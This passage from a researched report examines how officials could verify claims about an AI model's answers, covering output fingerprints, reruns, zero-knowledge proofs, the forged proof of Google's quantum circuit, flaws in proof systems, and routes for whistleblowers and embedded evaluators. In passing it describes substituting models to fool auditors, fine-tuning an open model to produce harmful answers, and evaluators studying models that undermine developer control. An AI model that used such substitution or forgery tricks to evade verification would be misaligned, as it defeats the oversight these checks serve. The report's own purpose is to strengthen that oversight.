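Someone who has the weights can check an answer from a much smaller record. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint every 32 tokens, containing the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer. Rounding differences between machines mainly disturb small numbers, so the largest ones stay nearly the same. The provider stores the positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes.

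To check a fingerprint, the verifier runs the finished text through the model in one pass and compares the 128 largest numbers with the fingerprint. The method rejects the text if more than 38 of them differ in scale. In tests across several processors and software versions, honest runs differed in at most 28. Adding a hidden instruction changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125.

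These were large changes, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight further training or a minor prompt change is much harder to detect. The engineer's two versions may differ only by slight further training, so a fingerprint might not distinguish them.

A fingerprint also shows only that the model processed a text, not that the model wrote it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a cheap model could write an answer and the expensive one could then read it to produce the fingerprint. A dishonest accuser could also write a harmful answer and have the model read it. The verifier therefore has to check separately that the model would have chosen those tokens.

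*INTELLECT-2* (2025), the report on a model trained partly on other people's computers, describes using TOPLOC along with a check on how contributors picked their tokens. Validators audit random batches, which contributors can't predict, up to 100 times faster than contributors can generate them. Contributors earn rewards for valid work and face penalties for invalid work.

### Running the test again

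An official who can use the original weights may not need a fingerprint. They can rerun the 200 requests with the settings in the engineer's log and count the harmful answers. Rounding and random sampling may change the wording of the answers, but if the log is genuine, the count should be close to 62.

The official can also check the old answers by running each one through the model and looking at the probability of every token. A real answer consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, while one the engineer invented would probably contain many unlikely tokens. An accuser who changed only a few words might still escape detection, so the new run is better evidence.

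The difficulty is giving the official access without letting the weights escape. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes an arrangement for rival countries that don't trust each other's chips, and so can't rely on enclaves:

1. Devices on the network cables record what the developer's machines do and give the verifier only signed hashes.
2. The developer keeps the underlying data.
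3. The verifier later picks random records, and the developer enters the matching data into a guarded set of computers with no outside connection.
4. Those computers rerun the work and release only an answer in a form that both sides have agreed on.

Different computers repeat the important calculations so that no single chip has to be trustworthy. The proposal is a working draft, and it relies on guards, cameras and inspections. Cankaya believes random checks can deter a cheater who needs to stay hidden, because a single failed check exposes them. But a mismatch may also come from a hardware error or a bug in the checking software, so the two sides have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

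Anchuri and colleagues describe how the official can settle a disagreement about an answer between two parties with the same weights, without rerunning everything. Both parties commit to their intermediate results, and the official compares them at the halfway point. If they match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise it began in the first. By halving the range each time, the official can find the first disputed step among a million in 20 rounds, then recalculate only that step. The method works if at least one party is honest and both use arithmetic that gives identical results.

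### Comparing the methods with full proofs

| | Extra cost | What it reveals | What the verifier has to trust | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | 72 to 94 times the cost of running the model, for FlashProve | The text and usually the architecture | The proof system, its software and the link from the commitment to the model | Nothing, if someone else with the weights makes the proof |
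| Secure enclave | About 7% for ordinary text generation on graphics processors | Only what the agreed program releases | The chip maker and everyone with physical access | Load the weights, unless someone else has them |
| Commit and open | Milliseconds for a path check, or 12–14% for CommitLLM | Some weights and intermediate numbers | The weight commitment, and that the cheating is not small and targeted | Record the run and answer challenges |
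| TOPLOC fingerprint | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and one pass by the verifier | Little to the public, but the verifier needs the weights | The verifier's own run, and a separate check of token choice | Record the run and share the weights |
| Rerunning the test | About the cost of the original test | Everything, unless it happens in a guarded room | Whoever runs the test, and that the weights are the right ones | Give access to the weights |

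Like FlashProve-Next, commit-and-open methods and fingerprints need a record made during the original run, so they cannot confirm the 62 answers already in the engineer's log if the company kept only text. An official could repeat the test in an enclave or a guarded room with about as much computation as running the model normally, but only if somebody supplied the weights.

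## How an accepted proof can still be false: Google's withheld quantum circuit

An enclave requires the official to trust a chip, and a spot check leaves some room for cheating. A full proof avoids both problems, but a mistake in the program that the proof is about can still let a false claim pass. This happened in 2026 to a team led by Google. The team had a file it considered too dangerous to publish and offered a proof about it instead, which makes the case the best public test so far of what the engineer wants to do.

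### The claim and the missing circuit

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web connections, software updates and Bitcoin payments. A large enough quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm, which calculates a private key from the matching public key. Nobody has built such a machine, and how large it must be is one clue to how soon someone might.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimates the resources needed for two new designs of a quantum attack. One needs at most 1,200 qubits, the quantum computer's error-corrected bits, and 90 million Toffoli gates, while the other needs 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and the number of these gates largely determines how long the attack takes. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million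 of them and roughly twice as many qubits.

The Google team had always published its quantum circuits, the exact lists of gates, so that others could check its estimates. This time it withheld the circuits because an attacker with a quantum computer could use them. It also could not publish the estimates without evidence, because cryptocurrency users might have ignored them, and the paper warns that unsupported estimates can damage public confidence enough to count as an attack themselves.

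The proof covers only one part of the algorithm, the addition of two points on the curve, which the full attack repeats 28 times. For the smaller design, the statement to be proved is that the team has a circuit for this step with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. For the other design, the limits are 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Anyone can calculate the totals for the full algorithm with a public formula. For the smaller design, 28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2<sup>16</sup>) is about 81 million gates, and the full algorithm needs 16 more qubits than the single step, or 1,191. Both totals are within the announced limits.

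Before Google's proof, a 2023 system called Cheesecloth could prove in zero knowledge that someone knew how to trigger a software flaw. Its developers tried it on well-known flaws such as Heartbleed. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls Google's proof the first to disclose a new vulnerability this way. Succinct sells the proving software and has an interest in making that claim, but Babbush and colleagues also describe earlier work as demonstrations on previously reported flaws.

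### Proving the run of an ordinary program

The proofs of inference in earlier sections use equations written specifically for language models. Google used a more general tool, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove runs of almost any program. The toy program that added two secret numbers also ran on a zkVM.

A developer writes the program in an ordinary programming language, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a simple processor. The zkVM then proves that each instruction changed the processor's contents as it should. Generating the proof takes much more computation than running the program, but the developer doesn't have to design new cryptography.

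Google used Succinct's zkVM, SP1. Its program took the secret circuit as input and did four things:

1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash and published it as a commitment.
2. It used another hash function to turn the circuit into 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the answer.
4. It counted the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates, and stopped with an error if either exceeded the stated limit.

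Ordinary computers cannot simulate most large quantum circuits, but Google's circuits belong to a restricted class that they can simulate. The run took billions of steps. SP1 split it into pieces of about 4 million instructions, proved each piece and combined the results into one short Groth16 proof. The Groth16 proof was essential for secrecy because SP1's proofs of the separate pieces do not hide the input.

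The verifier receives the proof, the circuit's hash, the limits and a verification key. The key is a short string that corresponds to one compiled program, so changing the program changes the key.

A zkVM would be a slow way to prove a large model's answers. A model with 32 billion weights does about 32 billion multiplications per token, at least as many as the steps in Google's entire run. But the engineer could use a zkVM for smaller jobs, such as proving that a committed test log contains 200 entries and that 62 of them are graded "harmful".

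### What 9,024 tests establish

Passing 9,024 independent tests is strong evidence that a circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, because a circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would pass them all with probability 0.99<sup>9,024</sup>, or about 2<sup>−130</sup>. Google did not prove that its circuits always give the right answer, but Shor's algorithm can tolerate a few wrong answers, so this was enough for Google's purpose.

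The program derived the test inputs from a hash of the circuit so that Google could not pick easy ones. This is the Fiat–Shamir method applied to testing, and it has the same weakness. A prover working alone can keep trying until a faulty circuit passes. Adding two gates that cancel each other out changes the hash, and therefore the tests, but not what the circuit computes. A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs would need about 2<sup>130</sup> attempts to pass, but one that fails on 0.1% would need only about 8,300.

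This is a practical concern. In ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to design more efficient circuits for the same step, entrants can search through harmless variations of a circuit until one passes every test (Long, Pender and colleagues, *ECDSA.Fail*, 2026). To check whether the winning circuits scored well only because of lucky tests, Long and colleagues reran a selection of them on a shared set of 50,000 inputs and found that the error rates remained small.

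A test of 200 requests would be far easier to manipulate. If the hash of the accuser's weight commitment determined which requests to draw from a pool, the accuser could get a new draw by changing the random values in the commitment.

### The forgery

In April, Trail of Bits produced a proof that Google's original verification software accepted. The supposed circuit had 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have beaten both of Google's circuits. The proof relied on two flaws Trail of Bits had found in Google's program, not on a discovery about quantum computing.

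The first flaw was that the program never checked whether gate types were valid, probably because every extra check adds computation to the proof. Each gate in the circuit file has a number for its type, and only 18 types exist. The program used this number twice, first to decide which counter to increase and then to carry out the gate. Trail of Bits found invalid numbers that made the program skip the counter and still carry out a Toffoli gate. The forged circuit used almost 6 million of these gates without the program counting any of them.

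The second flaw was that Google's program accepted gates that were not reversible. A quantum gate has to be reversible, meaning the state before it can always be worked out from the state after it. A Toffoli gate is reversible if its two inputs and its target are different bits, but Google's program also allowed all three to be the same bit. In that case a 1 flips to 0 and a 0 stays 0, so the gate erases the bit. Trail of Bits could use this erasure to build ordinary computer logic that no quantum computer could run as written, and present it as a quantum circuit.

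SP1 and Groth16 both worked correctly. The proof established only that Google's program had accepted some secret file and reported these limits. The file did not describe a quantum circuit within those limits, and nothing in the proof revealed this. Trail of Bits claimed zero gates but could have claimed any number, so a forger could have chosen a more believable one.

The same thing could happen with an evaluation attestation. A program that counts harmful answers has to read a file the accuser supplies. If a malformed entry made the program count each harmful answer twice, a valid proof could support a count of 62 when the real number was 31. Testing the program on normal files would not reveal the problem.

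### Why Google's result stood

Google repaired the program, and its revised paper, dated 17 April, gives proofs for the same two circuits under a new verification key. The forged proof matches only the old key. The forgery showed that the original proofs could not rule out bad circuits, but it did not show that Google's circuits were bad. The new proofs close the two known gaps.

Google could make new proofs because it still had the circuits, but an engineer who lost access to the weights after making a proof could not. A flaw discovered a year later might then leave the official with a worthless proof and no way to replace it. Showing the official part of the evidence at the start, such as a few of the answers, would provide some protection.

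In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) provided better confirmation with open designs that need similar resources. The table gives the figures for one point addition.

| | Qubits | Toffoli gates | What others can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | A proof |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | A proof |
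| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 claimed, 6.0 million used | The code that made the forgery |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | The design and code |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | The design and code |
| ECDSA.Fail, version adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | The design and code |

Schrottenloher's circuits show that circuits of this size are possible without requiring trust in Google's program, though they do not prove that Google's circuits exist. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argues that security teams can plan around these numbers with confidence now that the designs are open. Likewise, an official may want to see the test repeated before acting on the engineer's proof.

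### Whether to do it again

Craig Gidney, who found the improvement behind Google's circuits, had not expected the secret to last the year. The main idea was a cheaper way to multiply, and the team had already described it in a paper on a different algorithm. Schrottenloher read that paper and worked out the rest in two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, congratulates him and gives three reasons not to use the method again:

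- *It attracts attention.* Few people work on quantum computing, and announcing a secret solution could multiply the number working on that problem by a hundred. Gidney says the paper led directly to a public contest.
- *Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.* The mathematician George Dantzig once solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
- *It identifies who has the secret.* If quantum computers could already run the attack, criminals or governments would know whom to threaten.

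Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

The case for the method is that defenders need to know what resources an attack requires but do not need the attack itself. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) say that Google consulted the US government before publishing, and they urge other research teams to do the same. The proof did give the public a correct estimate two months before anyone published a method. But Google plans to finish its own move to safer cryptography in 2029, so two months of secrecy is short by comparison. Trail of Bits adds that a proof should not replace eventual disclosure, which lets defenders study the details and other researchers build on them. If Google released the circuits later, anyone could use its published hashes to check that they were the original ones.

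Gidney's first two reasons apply less to a model's weights than to a circuit. An expert who learns that a circuit exists might come up with it independently, but nobody could work out billions of trained weights that way. The wording that gets a model to help with a weapon is more like a circuit, and a public proof that such wording exists would encourage people to look for it. The engineer can largely avoid this by giving the proof to an official in confidence. The third reason is more serious for a whistleblower than for Google, whose researchers signed their paper. The company would learn from a proof about secret weights that somebody with access to them had made it.

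### Flaws in the proof systems

Google's mistakes were in its own program, but the software underneath can also have flaws. In January 2025, Succinct's *SP1 Security Update* told users of older versions to upgrade as soon as possible. According to GitLab's *SP1 has missing verifier checks and fiat-shamir observations* (2025), the verifier relied on a list from the prover without checking that it was correct. Blockworks' *Succinct's SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that SP1 also did not always enforce a marker that confirms a run has finished. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* explains that an attacker could combine two flaws to prove false statements.

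A Code4rena (2025) audit contest found eight more vulnerabilities in Succinct's system that autumn. In April 2026, three days before the revised Google paper, OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026) reported another serious vulnerability, in versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2. Nobody has shown a complete attack that uses it, but the notice warns against relying on the lack of one.

#### Leaving something out of the hash

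Sheoran and Wik, in *Unfaithful claims*, found the same mistake in six proof systems. In each, the hash that supplies the Fiat–Shamir random numbers left out a value that the verifier later used. A cheating prover could therefore choose that value after seeing the random numbers.

In the earlier matrix example, a prover who knew the random vector in advance could get a false row accepted. In real systems, a cheating prover has to solve a few equations instead of one. Sheoran and Wik could "prove" that they knew a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, even though mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s and so no counterexample exists.

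One of the six was Jolt, the system that Jolt Atlas extends to AI models. Its developers fixed the flaw in October 2025. Most of the repairs took one or two lines of code, and four of the teams made theirs within a week. The mistake is easy to miss because research papers usually describe the version with a live verifier and developers mostly test their systems with honest provers.

#### When the hash covers everything

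A more fundamental attack works even if the developers make no such mistake. Security arguments for Fiat–Shamir treat the hash as a truly random function, but it is a fixed, public calculation. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) designed a computation that includes this hash calculation. It can therefore compute which random point the verifier will check and adjust its output so that a false claim looks correct there.

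The attack targets a standard proof system based on GKR, the protocol that works back through a calculation layer by layer. It succeeds whichever hash function the system uses. Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to hide the trick in almost any program without changing what the program computes, so a reviewer who only compared inputs and outputs would find nothing wrong.

The attack works only if the attacker chooses the program and the system allows programs complex enough to compute the hash and the commitment. The developers of Expander, a system in commercial use, added defences after hearing of the attack. Very simple, standard calculations do not seem to be vulnerable. An accuser has much less room for the trick with a published model architecture than with their own program, so an official should be suspicious of an unusual architecture or unexplained extra steps.

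#### Checking the proof system by computer

Developers can reduce these risks by having a computer check the security argument, as FlashProve's developers did with Lean, but these checks can also contain mistakes. In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified SP1's handling of 62 processor instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for only 51 of them.

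One of the faulty theorems assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem even though it established nothing. Four others described reading one byte from memory when the instruction reads two or four. Lean can't detect that kind of error because it checks only whether a theorem has been proved, not whether the theorem describes the instruction correctly.

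Someone may also exploit an undiscovered flaw without leaving a trace. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, an article on quantum security, describes a flaw in the private payments of the cryptocurrency Zcash. Someone could have used it to counterfeit coins from 2022 until it was discovered in May 2026. Because the payments are secret, nobody can tell from the records whether anyone did.

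### Five questions to ask about a proof

An official who receives a proof from the engineer does not need to follow the mathematics, but does need an expert who can answer these questions:

1. *Is the statement the same as the claim?* The official should write the accusation in one sentence and compare it with what the program checks. "The model gave 62 harmful answers" is not the same as "the file contains 62 entries marked harmful". If other steps connect the two, as in Google's formula for the full attack, they should be public.
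2. *Who audited the checking program?* Trail of Bits could find the flaws because Google had published its program and clear instructions. The official should refuse a proof about a secret program, and should pay someone to attack the program with malformed files. The auditor should also compile it independently and confirm that the result has the stated verification key.
3. *Which version made the proof?* The official needs the version numbers of the program and the proof system, and should look for security notices about both. It is worth checking again before a hearing, since new flaws may have come to light. If possible, the engineer should make a second proof with an unrelated system, because a forger would then need a flaw in each.
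4. *What did the proof sample, and who chose the sample?* A proof may cover every answer, a random selection or only the ones the accuser liked. The official should ask what error rate could have escaped the test and how many times the accuser could have drawn a new sample.
5. *What does the proof assume?* Google's proof depends on a trusted setup and on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind the paper describes could forge it. A timestamp from before such machines existed would still show that a proof was not forged with one. The official should also ask what connects the commitment to the real model, because a perfect proof about the wrong weights is no evidence against the company.

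## Who can produce a proof: access to the weights and the link to the deployed model

Whoever produces a proof must have the weights, and there must be evidence that they belong to the company's model. An engineer may have access to the weights through their job, but linking those weights to the company usually requires a record that only the company can create.

### A proof needs the weights

A proof of inference is convincing because nobody can make one without weights that match the commitment. As a result, even an honest employee can't make one if they can only send requests to the model. For example, an engineer who has read all 200 answers on an internal results page can't prove that the model produced any of them.

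Computing time is no longer the main obstacle. Before FlashProve, the only proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). At that speed, the engineer's 200 answers would have taken about four months. By the earlier estimate, FlashProve needs 34 minutes, and its code is free to use. But the engineer would have to do the following on the company's machines:

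1. Copy the full weights to a machine with a data-centre graphics processor and a few hundred gigabytes of memory.
2. Convert the model to integers and adapt the prover to it. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Maverick, and a secret model with different kinds of layers would need new equations.
3. Commit to the weights, run the 200 requests and make the proofs.
4. Get about 3.8 gigabytes of proofs out of the building, along with a file of about 6.5 megabytes that, according to Razzaq, a verifier needs once for each commitment.

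Each of these steps can leave a trace. Weights are among a developer's most valuable files, so the company probably records who reads them. A job that copies all the weights and loads them into unfamiliar software looks much like the start of a theft. The company could dismiss the engineer for using the weights without permission, even if the proofs reveal nothing about the weights. The federal whistleblower immunity might not help, because it covers disclosing a trade secret but not breaking the law to obtain one. An engineer who bypassed access controls to make a proof would be in a much worse position than one who wrote down a hash.

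An engineer whose job is to run safety tests may already have permission to use the weights, though perhaps not to produce a proof. If the company's test system made a proof after every run, the engineer would only have to point to an existing one.

### Anyone can make a true proof about a bad model

Suppose a dishonest accuser downloads Qwen2.5-32B, the open model that Solberg used to test Sable, and fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples of compliance with dangerous requests. The accuser adjusts the training until the model gives 62 harmful answers to the 200 requests, then commits to the altered weights. A proof of those answers would be truthful, but it would provide no evidence about the company's model.

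If the company replied "that isn't our model", the official could not tell this accuser's proof from the engineer's. A zero-knowledge proof makes the problem harder because it hides the weights, so nobody can recognise them as a modified open model. The visible architecture is weak evidence, since an accuser who knows the company's layer sizes could copy them.

A company can exploit the same gap by having an auditor certify a cautious model and then serving a different one. Aguirre and Millet (2024) also raise this risk in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*.

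If the accused model is available to the public, its behaviour can partly link it to the accuser's weights. After the accuser has committed to some weights, the official could send 100 new, harmless questions to the company's service and ask for proofs of the committed model's answers to the same questions. A real copy should agree with the service much more often than an unrelated model would. But hidden instructions and random sampling would lower the agreement for a real copy, and an accuser could raise it for a false one by training it on the service's answers. The test also doesn't work for a version that the company uses only internally. It could justify a closer look at the company but not settle the accusation.

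### Ways to anchor a commitment

The simplest way to link a proof to the deployed model is for the company to publish a commitment to the weights under the model's name on the day of release. FlashProve's design assumes that the provider does this and then supplies proofs that the committed weights produced its replies. In one use that Constantin lists, outside evaluators could confirm that they are testing the model that customers receive. The company should also publish the ordinary hash of the weights file, and publish a new commitment and hash whenever it changes the model.

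A commitment made at release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The 62 harmful answers may have come from a version that the company never released under that name, in which case no published commitment would cover that version.

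A developer may also digitally sign the weights files of internal versions so that its servers load only approved models. If the signed record contains the model's name and the hash of its weights, the company cannot easily disown a file with that hash. The engineer could then use this security signature as evidence, much as journalists use the signatures on emails.

Aguirre and Millet went further with a prototype called AICert. A security chip in the server measures the software, then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights in a certificate, which is evidence of how the weights were produced. They demonstrated it only on Microsoft's cloud, for fine-tuning with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Neither kind of signature shows that customers received answers from the signed model.

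Escrow would preserve the evidence if a company deleted its own copy. An independent custodian would hold an encrypted copy of each deployed version and check that its hash matches the published one. The company and the custodian would agree beforehand when to release the copy, for instance once openly available models are at least as capable in every dangerous skill the company tracks. Anyone could then rerun the old tests, if the custodian had also kept the software and settings. Until then, questions about the encrypted copy could be answered with proofs of inference.

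Thieves could target the second copy, although several organisations could each hold part of the decryption key. The agreed conditions might also not be met for years. That delay would be acceptable for checking a historical claim, but not for warning people about a model they are using now.

A confidential filing with a regulator seems to suit the engineer's case best. The company would file a commitment for every version it uses or tests for dangerous abilities, including internal versions. An official who received a hash from the engineer could look it up without alerting the company. The company could still file a false value or leave a version out, so inspectors would need to check a few filings against the actual files, and the law would need to punish false entries. If a genuine test log contained the hash of a version missing from the register, the omission would warrant investigation.

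### What companies publish today

Open models are easy to link to specific weights because anyone can hash the weights, and Nvidia signs the models in its download catalogue. Developers of closed models generally identify them by name or version number. A customer cannot tell from the name whether the weights have changed from one day to the next.

The laws and codes that apply to these developers require little more. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information, but not a hash or commitment that identifies the weights. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI fill in a documentation form that includes evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, where this is available. They keep the form for the AI Office and provide it on request, so a hash on the form could help an official but would not give the public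 a reference to check a model against.

Anthropic has published a way to make hidden commitments to weights, but its FlashProve results are for Meta's open model, not Claude. The company already keeps a public ledger with thousands of hashes of security reports, and a similar list for its models would take much less work.

### The engineer acts alone

Suppose the engineer has access to both versions of the model and proves that the earlier one gave 4 harmful answers and the later one 62. The official receives valid proofs and two commitments that nobody outside the company has seen before. The proofs show that two such models exist, but not who made them.

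The engineer's best available reference point is the hash of the weights in the company's own test log. Someone would still have to show that this hash and the commitment in the proof refer to the same weights, and the official would have to confirm that the log is genuine. Both tasks depend on the company, which has the log and the weights.

So the official would still have to investigate, even with the proofs. The proofs might persuade the official to start, but a hash of the log and a clear account of its contents could do that with much less risk to the engineer. Under present conditions, the engineer should leave the weights alone and write down the version's name, the hash of its weights, the time of the run and where the log is.

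### A regulator requires the proof

An official with the necessary powers could use those details to make the company prove its own answers:

1. The official orders the company to preserve the log and both versions of the model.
2. Under supervision, the company hashes each weights file and makes a proof-system commitment from the same file.
3. The official compares the file hashes with those in the log and with the ones from the engineer.
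4. The company runs the 200 requests with the settings in the log and proves every answer.
5. The official checks the proofs and has someone grade the answers.

Under this arrangement, the work falls to the company, which already has the weights, the machines and the staff. The engineer never touches the weights, and the hash the engineer wrote down stops the company from substituting a safer version. Even if the engineer's name stays secret, the company may be able to guess who knew about that particular run.

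The company might refuse or say it no longer has the later version. Baker and colleagues mention that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. A similar rule for AI would have to require companies to keep old weights for a fixed period. Otherwise, inspectors could not tell a company that deleted them for ordinary reasons from one that destroyed evidence.

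A regulator with this much power may not need a zero-knowledge proof. It could order a rerun in a secure enclave or guarded room, which would take far less computation, and inspectors have to supervise the second step anyway. A proof is worth the extra work if the result has to convince people who were not there, such as a court or a foreign government that doubts the regulator. It can also save repeat visits, because once inspectors have anchored the commitment, the company could answer later questions about the same weights by sending proofs.

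### An evaluator with inside access runs the test

In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it is doing this because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR can examine this material and publish its conclusions. This addresses the same problem as a zero-knowledge proof, but readers have to trust METR.

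The terms would suit an employee like the engineer fairly well. The Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes six METR researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

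If the engineer's company had a similar arrangement, the engineer could tell an evaluator about the 62. The evaluator could then find the log, compare the hash of the weights, rerun the 200 requests on the original floating-point model, and check which version customers were using. None of this would require converting the model to integers or arguing about an unfamiliar commitment.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they can use saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. Each has its own task:

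- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce is reviewing the company's internal alignment tests on site for six weeks, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is the closest task to the engineer's concern, though it focuses on behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
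- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

If an employee has a concern outside these tasks, it may be nobody's job to pursue it. Employees may also be unable to raise concerns in confidence. If someone contacts Apollo's team without having been approved by OpenAI in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

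Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Under a rule like this, the engineer's hash could be more useful than the engineer's testimony, because it would lead the evaluator to a particular log, and the evaluator could then confirm the employee's remark independently by rerunning the test.

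The main objection to these arrangements is that the evaluator works there with the company's permission. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic set out its terms. The ban on vetoes answers part of the complaint, but a company that voluntarily invites an evaluator in can still end the arrangement. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating a concern, which would make it harder for a company to end an awkward inquiry quietly.

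| | The engineer alone | A regulator requires proof | An evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the weights | The engineer, perhaps without permission | The company, under supervision | The evaluator, with permission |
| What ties them to the company | Usually nothing an outsider can check | The inspection and the hash in the log | The evaluator's own examination |
| What can stop it | Access controls, or the reply "not ours" | Weak legal powers, or deleted weights | A narrow task, redactions, or the end of the agreement |
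| Risk to the engineer | High | Lower, though the company may guess the source | Depends on whether the conversation is confidential |

### What a proof adds for someone with lawful access

An evaluator who has the weights can learn the score by running the test, so a proof would mainly benefit other people. A reader who shares Gyges's doubts about METR could check a proof without trusting METR's account of the answers, but would still need a reason to believe the commitment belongs to the company's model.

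Proofs could also help with redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. If Apollo had a proof that revealed only the evaluation score, readers could check the score while the transcripts stayed secret. OpenAI might also object to publishing the score, and cryptography would not settle that dispute.

Evaluators who work through an API have more to gain from proofs. In June, OpenAI gave METR API access to what it described as the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, and to a "railfree" version, for a review (METR 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. If OpenAI had published a commitment to the weights and supplied proofs with the answers, METR could have checked that the answers came from those weights. Customers could later have made the same check on their own answers.

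Inside access also ends, after six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. An evaluator could publish the hash of the weights it tested and a matching proof-system commitment. This would give the public a lasting reference from outside the company, and it would take far less work than proving every answer. A future whistleblower could then point to a model that an independent organisation had already identified.

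### The record of use so far

The published results for zkLLM, FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next come from technical demonstrations on open models. None supported a whistleblower's complaint, a regulator's decision or a court judgment. As of early December 2026, FlashProve had been public for only about a month, and Anthropic says such proofs could later contribute to checks on AI companies. Google's proof about its quantum circuits is the nearest practical precedent, but it concerned a circuit rather than a model, and Google made it voluntarily.

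These demonstrations give little indication of how a judge would treat a proof of inference. In an American federal court, an expert would probably have to explain it. Judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence can consider whether others have tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether specialists accept it. The theoretical chance of a false proof is tiny, but the forgery of Google's proof came from a programming mistake. Nobody can give a reliable rate for such mistakes, so a company's lawyers could question the expert about them.

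### If officials start to expect proof

Better proofs could make it easier for a company to dismiss accusations from honest employees who don't have one. The company could answer every accusation by saying that a truthful accuser would have proved it, which would sound reasonable to someone who knew that the technology existed but not who could use it.

Some invented numbers show why the reply is weak. Suppose an official thinks an accusation is 50% likely to be true, and that only one honest accuser in 50 could supply a proof. If the accuser supplies none, the probability falls only to about 49.5%, because nearly all honest accusers would also lack one. Now suppose the official asks the company for a proof, and that an innocent company would supply one 80% of the time and a guilty company 10% of the time. If the company refuses, the probability rises to about 82%. The second set of numbers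 is more debatable, because real companies may have good reasons to refuse, including secrecy and the work involved. But a missing proof is usually stronger evidence against the party that has the weights than against an accuser who doesn't.

Expecting proof could also push employees to take more risks. Someone who could have reported a concern with a date and a file name might copy the weights first, giving the company a solid reason to dismiss them. People who know about a skipped test or a manager's instructions could not provide a proof, because there may be no computation to prove.

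In their 2025 report on verifying international agreements, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology and three on people, including whistleblowers. Each layer, once fully built, is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

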